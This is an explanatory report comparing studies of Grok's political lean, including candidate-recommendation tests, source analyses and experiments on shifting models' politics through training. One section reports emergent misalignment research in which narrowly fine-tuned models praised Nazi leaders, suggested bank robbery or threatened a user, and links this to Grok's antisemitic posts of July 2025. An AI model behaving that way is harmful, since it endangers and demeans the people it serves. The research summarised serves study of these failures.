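All the propositions on immigration and punishment in this table are worded so that agreement is the stricter answer, and Grok tended to support whatever it was asked to write about. On 50 of the 107 propositions, most of its texts gave only arguments in favour, compared with 2 for OpenAI's model. This tendency would raise Grok's scores on deportation even if it did not favour deportation.

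The habit can't explain the gender results, because Grok supported one proposition and opposed the other, taking the conservative side on both. It also can't explain the low correlation, because raising all of Grok's scores by the same amount wouldn't change it. So Grok did rank the issues differently from its rivals. For immigration, the best check would be propositions worded the other way, and the list includes some, such as one on returning to permanent residence permits as the norm.

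Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's distance from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates, at 1.49 points from each. Grok was further from the Left Party and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats than the other models were. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. The measure is also crude. Parties always score 1 or 2 in one direction or the other, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party.

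Grok complied in 93% of cases when asked to argue for a proposition and in 97% when asked to argue against it, much as the other models did. Users can therefore easily override its default stance. Human coders had not yet finished checking the labels when Bruinsma and colleagues published these results.

### Whom to vote for

On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research team Convovo published *Ask a Model to Take a Side*, for which it had asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend candidates. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) names Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, as a partner in the study. In *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), the Taiwanese journalist 林 reconstructed the method and main figures from Convovo's public code and data.

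Convovo sent its questions through the API and let each model use its maker's own web search. It identified the race in each prompt, such as a state's US Senate election, but didn't list the candidates. It asked whom the user should vote for and told the model to give one name, without hedging or merely presenting both sides. Convovo asked about 479 races for Congress and state governor three times each, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

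| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Anything else, such as an independent | 24 | 13 |

Among answers that chose one of the two main parties, Grok picked the Republican 91.7% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97.4% of the time. These rates exclude refusals, which were frequent even though the prompt forbade evasion. Across all answers, including refusals, Grok recommended Republicans 66% of the time and GPT recommended Democrats 75% of the time.

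IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) describes stark differences in the two models' sources and search patterns. Begeek reports that Grok relied notably on conservative sources, and Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the slant to the choice of sources and topics.

That explanation is plausible, because one-sided documents did shift models' answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. But Grok wrote its own search queries and chose which results to use. A model that already favoured Republicans might look up border security first and choose a conservative outlet's account of it. The sources would then be a result of the lean as well as a cause. One way to test this would be to give Grok only the pages that GPT had found. If Grok still chose Republicans, its sources could not be the main reason.

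### The run without search

Convovo also tried a version with web search switched off, in which the prompt named the candidates and their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, for a refusal rate of at least 92%, up from 26% in the main run. GPT refused all three times in 43 races.

Convovo's results don't establish that Grok's support for Republicans came from its searches, because the two runs differed in two ways. The main run allowed search and did not name the candidates, while the second run named the candidates and did not allow search. Grok hardly chose anybody in the second run, and either change alone could have been enough to make it refuse. It may have had no current information to base a recommendation on, or the list with party labels may have made the question look more like a request for a political endorsement, which its training or instructions discouraged.

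Separating the effects of web search and the candidates' names requires asking the question with search on and off, both with and without the names. The version with both search and names would be the most informative. If Grok still chose Republicans, its refusals would more likely be due to the missing search results, whereas widespread refusal would suggest that the names were the cause. Convovo also tried the original wording without search, and Begeek reports that Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access. If that figure comes from the original wording, losing search was enough to make Grok refuse, though the sample is small.

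A refusal does not reveal what the model would otherwise have chosen. The run without search can therefore show that Grok became unwilling to answer, but not that it is neutral between Republicans and Democrats.

Hidden input text also complicates the main result. Convovo added no system prompt, but every request to Grok contained about 1,240 more input tokens than the researchers had sent. According to 林, the researchers could neither see nor remove this text. At the usual ratio of words to tokens, it would be around 900 words long, about ten times the length of the instruction that apparently made the @grok bot talk about South Africa in May 2025.

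The hidden text may be a harmless description of Grok's search tool, which the model needs in order to use the tool and which can be long. If the extra tokens were still there with search off, though, such a description could not account for all of them. The text could just as well contain guidance on elections or on which media to trust, as several of xAI's published prompts from 2025 did. Because Convovo measured Grok 4.7 together with these unknown instructions from SpaceXAI, its result cannot show whether the preference for Republicans came from training.

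Ordinary users would not have received these recommendations. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused. OpenAI correctly objected that API tests do not represent what using ChatGPT is like, but this objection applies less to products that other companies build on the API.

### What the models read about the Senate races

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), published after the election, gives a different picture of Grok's sources. Its main subject is the models' choice of pages. Miyazaki and Thompson asked Grok and four other models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November, and collected more than 15,750 answers. The question left each model to select the information a voter needed.

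Grok used the New York Times, a leading liberal newspaper, more than any other news outlet, despite Musk's complaints about legacy media. GPT favoured the Associated Press, Claude favoured Yahoo, and Gemini favoured the public broadcaster PBS.

This does not necessarily contradict the report that Grok relied on conservative sources, because the most-cited outlet can still account for a small share of all citations. If Grok took 6% of its citations from the Times and 4% from each of five conservative outlets, the Times would rank first, but the conservative outlets together would account for more than three times as many citations. The questions were also different. Grok can answer a general question about a Senate race with dates, candidates and issues, which a national newspaper covers well, but when told to choose one candidate it needs reasons to prefer somebody.

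Miyazaki and Thompson found that Grok searched broadly, looking up the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Two models would be very unlikely to use the same sources even if neither had a political preference, so a difference in sources is not in itself evidence of a slant.

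### How the results fit together

| Test | Grok version | Task | Web search | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khetan and Khetan, March | 4.1 | Play a character in 20 scenarios | None mentioned | The only one of eight models on the right; lean not statistically significant |
| Schaul, June | 4.3 | Answer in 30 words | None mentioned | 40% left only, 33% right only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, September | 4.3 | Write texts on 107 propositions | None mentioned | Further right than rivals on several issues; equally close to the main centre-left and centre-right parties |
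| Convovo, October | 4.7 | Recommend one candidate | On | 92% Republican among two-party choices |

The first three results are all consistent with a model that is near the centre on average, takes strong positions on both the left and the right, and is to the right of most of its rivals. Schaul tested the same version of Grok as Bruinsma and colleagues, and both studies found it conservative on gender but close to the middle overall.

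Grok may look much more partisan in Convovo's result largely because of the task. Suppose a model sides with Republicans on immigration, crime and gender law, and with Democrats on health care, taxes on the wealthy, campaign finance and the death penalty. A test with one question on each issue would place it slightly to the left, by four to three. But if the same model had to recommend a candidate in 100 races, and began each time by looking up the candidates' records on immigration and crime, it would choose the Republican in all 100. The races repeat one decision with different names, so a figure of 92% shows how consistently Grok made that decision and is weak evidence of how conservative its views are. Spektrum's remark about topics fits this explanation.

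OpenAI's models show how much the task can matter. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were one-sided under the Post's instructions, but far fewer were without them. On 77 of the 107 propositions in the Swedish test, most texts by OpenAI's model were balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol then chose Democrats in nearly every race in which it picked one of the two main parties. These were different versions, but OpenAI's politics are unlikely to have changed that much within a few months.

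Grok also changed between the tests. *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7, the version Convovo tested, had a new base model and a new set of safeguards. Giving Convovo's question to Grok 4.3, or the Swedish propositions to Grok 4.7, would show how much of the difference came from the model.

Grok's willingness to recommend candidates is harder to explain. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested how 12 models matched voters to parties. Grok 4.1 Fast refused least often, in 6.7% of cases, and chose Democrats in 45.0% and Republicans in 48.3%. The near-even split suggests that Grok did not simply favor one party when given a voter's views. Convovo's question included no such views, so Grok had to decide what mattered. But without search, Grok 4.7 refused in over 90% of attempts, even when given the candidates' names. SpaceXAI may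 have made later versions more cautious about elections, or Grok may treat matching a voter's stated views as more acceptable than giving its own advice.

The answers on gender also conflict with earlier findings. In the New York Times's 2025 test, Grok's answers on social issues such as abortion had moved to the left, but in 2026 trans rights and gender law were among the subjects on which it argued most clearly for the right. The tests' questions overlap only partly, and a model can support legal abortion while opposing a third legal gender. However, both 2026 tests used the API, which leaves out the public bot's instructions, and the Times had found Grok's answers there close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. By mid-2026, Grok's API answers on these subjects were no longer close to theirs. Either the model had changed or SpaceXAI was adding text to developers' requests that shifted the answers.

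None of these studies tested the @grok bot on X.

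## Why Grok's defaults held for so long, and what experiments show about moving them

In September 2025, almost two years after Musk promised to change Grok's politics, the version without the public bot's prompt still gave much the same political answers as ChatGPT and Gemini. By mid-2026 Grok took the conservative side on gender law more often than its rivals did, even through the API. Researchers, journalists and Musk have proposed explanations for the earlier similarity. The internet may lean left, the training that makes chatbots polite may push them that way, or Grok may have picked up its politics from other chatbots. Some people think the answers follow the evidence, others that the tests exaggerate or even create the lean, and others that xAI kept editing prompts instead of retraining the model. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions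 about Grok.

### The text Grok learned from

Musk has blamed the internet for Grok's defaults since 2023, and did so again after Grok's antisemitic posts. On 12 July 2025, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The next day he said there was far more left-wing nonsense online than right-wing nonsense, and added that "the right doesn't write very much".

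The available counts support him on which way the data leans. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training collection they sampled. Different developers had assembled the pretraining collections, but the stances in them were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. xAI would probably have ended up with a similar mix even if it had gathered every page itself.

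The subjects of the documents partly match how Grok's answers shifted. Left-leaning documents more often concerned minority rights and gender equality, while right-leaning ones concerned markets, taxation and gun laws. In the New York Times's test, the 2025 prompts moved Grok to the right mainly on government and the economy, and its answers on discrimination moved left. Abortion is an exception, because right-leaning documents also dealt with abortion law, yet Grok moved left on abortion.

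Musk uses "garbage" to mean material that is wrong, and a count of left-leaning documents does not show that they are wrong. A more left-leaning collection also does not reliably produce a more left-leaning model. The Pile had the highest ratio of left to right among the pretraining collections, about 2.6 to 1, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model that leaned slightly toward restricting immigration. This is a weak counterexample because many of Pythia's answers were unusable. Grokipedia is a better one. Grok adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia, but the early studies that Koch and Posztos cite found that Grokipedia's framing was further to the right. Since the source text was often the same, xAI's instructions or Grok's later training probably caused the shift.

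Grok's training text also included other chatbots' answers. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) suggested that developers had trained their assistants on output from ChatGPT, the first to become popular, and had passed on its left-leaning preferences. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* made the same suggestion about Grok. The idea is more credible for Grok than for most models, because Grok refused a request in OpenAI's name and Musk later admitted to distillation. But the Pile, which dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, has the same lean, which suggests that ChatGPT was not the main source. Rozado also thought it would be surprising if ChatGPT's answers had determined the politics of every model he tested.

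### Training for kindness, and the trouble with base models

The New York Times attributed chatbots' left lean partly to post-training that encourages "kind and fair" responses, according to eWeek. Raters who mark down a hurtful remark about immigrants may also unintentionally teach a model to oppose deportation. In his 2024 study, Rozado similarly suggested that a model might extend ordinary cultural norms to political questions, and he warned against treating its lean as proof that a company intended it.

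If this is right, base models should be close to neutral, finished assistants should lean left, and the lean should be largest on questions about vulnerable groups. Rozado's results seemed to fit. In December 2023 and January 2024 he gave 24 assistants, including Grok, 11 political tests ten times each. Most of them scored left of centre on nearly every test. The clearest exception was the Nolan Test, where most scored as moderate, and he could not explain why. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre.

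The base models' scores are hard to interpret. Given a statement about taxes and four possible answers, a base model may add a fifth answer or start a news article instead of choosing one. Rozado added phrases such as "I select the answer:" to prompt a choice, but 42% of the base models' responses were still invalid, compared with 11% for the assistants. The program that matched responses to the permitted options was also less reliable for base models, agreeing with Rozado's own reading 56% of the time, compared with 93% for assistants.

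Random answers also score near the centre on these tests, so noise looks like neutrality. A base model that chooses the left-wing option 70% of the time when it engages with the question, but answers four questions in five more or less at random, will choose that option only 54% of the time overall. Rozado therefore called this part of his results inconclusive. Pretraining could create a lean that researchers can measure only after a model has been trained to answer questions, even if that training is politically neutral. The mild left lean that Rozado found in base models' free text in 2025 fits this possibility. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does not score base models.

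Scoring programs called reward models provide better evidence that raters' preferences lean left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. Each model scored 13,855 pairs of statements, with a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same topic in each pair. All three scored the left-wing statements higher on average. Kindness doesn't explain the pattern well, because the lean was strongest on climate change and animal rights and did not stand out on LGBTQ rights. On taxes, the right-wing statements scored higher.

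Grok's record partly fits the kindness explanation, because its answers on discrimination were harder to move right than those on the economy. But xAI had told its tutors to look out for "woke ideology", so their ratings should have worked against the lean. *Value Drifts* (2025), which follows models' values through post-training, may explain why the ratings had so little effect. The sample answers that a model imitates set its values early. Ratings usually change those values very little afterwards, because the two answers in a typical comparison express nearly the same values. When the researchers made the two answers differ more, the ratings could override the values learned from the samples.

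Suppose Grok wrote two answers about a diversity quota at Disney and both approved of it. A tutor who chose the better one would have taught Grok to argue for quotas more skilfully. To change that stance, someone would have had to write critical answers for Grok to imitate, or at least include one in the comparison. xAI hasn't disclosed how often its tutors did this.

### Whether the facts lean left

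Others respond to Musk's complaint by arguing that a model that is right about vaccines, the climate and elections will often agree with the party that accepts expert opinion on those subjects, and that a company can't remove this political lean without making the model less accurate. Techdirt made a similar argument when it accused Musk of treating factual accuracy as woke. The best example from Grok's record is its answer on political violence, which the prompt of 6 July 2025 changed from correct to false.

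Fulay and colleagues tested whether training models for truth produces a political lean. They trained reward models based on three sizes of Pythia, using four collections of true and false statements that covered everyday facts, science, claims based on Wikipedia and common misconceptions. Before training, they removed the few examples with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the models scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones. The lean was usually larger in larger models. A much simpler program that could detect only short runs of words showed a similar pattern on just one of the four collections, so differences in style probably explain little of the result.

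Training a model to be truthful can evidently give it a political lean, but these results do not show that left-wing views are correct. The models trained on facts favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, and they favoured the right on the death penalty and taxes. Science questions cannot establish whether unions are good or executions are just. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-wing ones sound more like statements of fact.

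Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) tested accuracy more directly in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*. When they told seven models, including Grok 2, to act as a right-wing person, accuracy on politically sensitive questions fell noticeably, especially on religion and conspiracy theories. But a model playing a right-wing person may imitate one who believes conspiracy theories. It could become more conservative about taxes or immigration without imitating such a person.

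Whether moving right makes Grok less accurate depends on the subject. Moving right on political violence made it wrong, but it couldn't be wrong about whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, because that question has no correct answer. The accuracy argument explains why Grok went on contradicting its conservative users about vaccines, but not why it endorsed diversity programmes.

### Whether the tests create the lean

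Critics argue that the political lean measured by questionnaires may come from the method. In the best-known version of this criticism, summarised in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), Paul Röttger and colleagues asked whether such a test was a political compass or a "spinning arrow". They showed that a model's answers change with small differences in wording and when it no longer has to pick an option.

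Rozado replied that the results consistently lean in the same direction. He had randomly varied the wording around each question, and a model's score on a test typically varied by only about 8% between attempts. He accepted the objection to forced choice, and added that a model that gives strong answers on both sides can still score near the centre. Grok 4 later gave strong answers on both sides in Promptfoo's test.

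The test format can exaggerate a political lean, but it did not create Grok's, which also appeared in open answers. The first complaints about Grok, in December 2023, concerned such answers, and in 2025 American readers of both parties judged xAI's models to slant left in ordinary prose. The format also can't explain why Grok differed from other models in 2026, when all of them answered the same questions under the same rules.

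### How cheaply training moves the answers

Rozado also showed how little it takes to change a model's score on such a test. He built the first version of RightWingGPT in early 2023 by training one of OpenAI's models further on right-leaning answers. His report for the Manhattan Institute gives the computing cost as $300, and Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems* puts the training data at about 5,000 examples. For the 2024 study, he repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 31,848 pieces of text from magazines such as National Review, authors such as Thomas Sowell, and answers the model had generated on request. The new version scored on the right, and a left-wing counterpart trained on about the same amount of text scored on the left.

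In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) did the same with two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using only one graphics processor. They collected 9,000 posts from Truth Social and had a larger model write a question to go with each. They also produced 2,800 examples, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Both kinds of data moved the models to the right. Training on the posts without the questions worked much less well. If the same holds for larger models, the X posts that xAI added to Grok's training data in 2024 may have done little on their own to change its politics.

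Neither money nor data can therefore explain why Grok stayed close to ChatGPT. This is the best argument that xAI relied on prompts and did not seriously try to retrain the model. Musk's remark about spending several hours on the system prompt describes that approach. If this view is right, changes should appear and disappear with the prompts, the model should resemble its rivals without them, and its answers should change permanently only when the company trains for it. This matches what happened in 2025. The later shift in the API answers on gender also fits, unless SpaceXAI produced it by adding text to developers' requests.

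xAI did try to retrain Grok through its tutors' guidelines, and Grok 3 scored somewhat closer to the centre than its rivals. The signal from xAI's ratings may have been too weak. The company may also have held back because such training changes more than politics.

### Changing some answers and leaving the rest alone

Rozado wanted RightWingGPT to score further right on questionnaires, and it did. A company selling an assistant also needs it to change its answers only on the intended subjects, give the new answers however the user asks, and stay as capable and civil as before. Experiments show that this is much harder than changing a questionnaire score.

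In his 2025 study, Rozado found that even RightWingGPT used phrases typical of Republicans in Congress only slightly more than phrases typical of Democrats. This may be partly because the Republican phrases are rarer in everyday English, but it also suggests that a model can adopt conservative positions without writing much like a conservative.

Korver and colleagues, two of whom had worked on PoliTune, measured what its training had done to other abilities. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on logic, with these results:

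| Model | Before political training | After left-wing training | After right-wing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.6% | 45.0% | 26.6% |

Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the right-wing Mistral had lost almost all its measured ability. Korver and colleagues attribute the loss to the quality of the social media data. Right-wing opinions are probably not the cause, because Llama lost ten points after left-wing training and almost none after right-wing training. Better text can avoid this damage. Graham and colleagues used careful academic prose, and their politically trained versions of GPT-4.1 solved school mathematics problems as well as the original did.

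Prompting a model harms its abilities less than training does, but it can change how the model treats people. Korver and colleagues had models complete sentences about ordinary Americans, changing only whether the person was "liberal" or "conservative". They scored the difference from −10 to 10, with negative scores meaning kinder descriptions of liberals. Grok 2 scored −0.75 by default, −2.50 when told to act as a left-wing person and 1.37 when told to act as a right-wing one. The two PoliTune models scored only 1.00 and 0.50 after right-wing training. The role-playing models also stayed further left than the trained ones, whichever side they were told to take, so instructions left more of the original lean in place.

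The hardest requirement is selectivity, which means changing a model's answers on one subject without changing them on others. When Graham and colleagues tested their models on economics itself, a few examples in the prompt moved the answers nearly as far as training did. The difference between the two methods was larger on other subjects, where training sometimes produced answers nobody would want. The model with right-leaning economics training gave extreme answers 28% of the time when asked simple questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people. The original model never did. Another version, trained on only 62 right-leaning answers about business and finance, said that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve".

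The side effects also appeared on both sides of politics. On prompts that invited hard-left views, the right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the spread to other subjects. The right-leaning model then differed significantly from the original on only two of ten political subjects outside economics, while the left-leaning model still differed on all ten, though by about half as much.

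Narrow training doesn't always spread this way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* predicted that a model trained to support coastal teams would become more liberal and one trained to support southern teams more conservative. On nine questions chosen in advance, the two models gave mostly similar answers, with no clear lean either way. Harmless data can also have harmful effects unrelated to ideology. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini that, after training on a general set of instructions and answers, threatened to kill a user for voting. Engineers therefore can't predict the side effects from the topic of the data and have to test for them.

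### Emergent misalignment and the posts of July 2025

Experiments on emergent misalignment produced the most dramatic side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The data did not mention politics or violence, but the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including some that praised Nazi leaders. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

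Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then said they needed money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to reverse the damage done by training on insecure code.

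On this account, later training doesn't create the villain, because the model already learned how such a character talks from its pretraining text. The study of the persona subspace supports this. Blocking the relevant activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that training produced them up to 45.4% of the time. Li, Dai and colleagues disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They found no single direction of misalignment that carried over between models, and they argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona and depends on the data and its format.

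Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that the format of training data matters. They traced the relevant patterns back to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on questions and answers with the same content did. Agiza and colleagues similarly found that posts from Truth Social moved a model much more effectively when presented as answers to questions.

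Grok's posts about Hitler clearly resemble emergent misalignment. But emergent misalignment comes from training, so removing a block of instructions would not have cured it, and the private Grok tab had behaved normally. Graham and colleagues tried to produce the effect by putting examples of insecure code in a prompt, and failed. This gives some support to Ian Bicking's doubt that a prompt could have caused the posts. But examples of insecure code are a much weaker influence than an instruction to match the tone of a thread full of antisemitic jokes.

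The experiments do help explain how instructions about tone could lead a model to praise Hitler. If a model contains a ready-made offensive character, telling it not to fear offending people may bring out much of that character at once. The experiments also show what could have gone wrong if xAI had trained Grok on the "politically incorrect" statements that Musk requested from X users in June 2025, especially if it had turned them into questions and answers.

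### How far documents move a stance

Triedman and Shmatikov measured how much a model's stance shifts in response to the text it reads while answering. Their test, MillStone, uses 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon site. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions, first with no arguments, then with arguments for one side only, three arguments against one, or equal numbers on both sides. Because of the cost, they tested Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only the ten issues that most divided the other models.

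They calculated each model's score on an issue as follows:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × change in the share of answers) / 9

The score counts only sets of arguments that reversed the model's usual answer. Each set has a weight of 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three against one and 3 for an equal split. Suppose a model supports a policy in 67% of its answers, and the share falls to 14% when it reads three arguments against the policy and one in favour. The change of 0.53 has a weight of 2 and adds about 12 points to the score for that issue.

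Grok 3 averaged 10.6 over the ten issues, the highest of the nine models and about 39% above the median. Grok 3 mini averaged 5.7, the lowest. Models from the same company can evidently differ widely in how readily they follow the text they are given.

Grok 3's result suggests another reason the public chatbot's answers stayed conventional. If most search results come from mainstream sources, a model this responsive will tend to repeat mainstream views however it was trained. xAI's instructions to distrust the media can be read as an attempt to prevent this. The same responsiveness may have contributed to Grok 4.7's preference for Republicans when Convovo let it search.

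MillStone also recorded refusals similar to those Grok gave in Convovo's run without search. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83% of the time when it had no arguments to read, but it stopped declining when Triedman and Shmatikov gave it arguments, even in equal numbers for both sides.

Such responsiveness is a problem for a company that wants its assistant to hold a particular stance, because other people write most of the pages the assistant reads. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. After Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument in favour, it opposed the law in 6.7% of its answers. For eight of the nine models, they found at least one issue on which a single opposing argument moved the answers by more than 50%.
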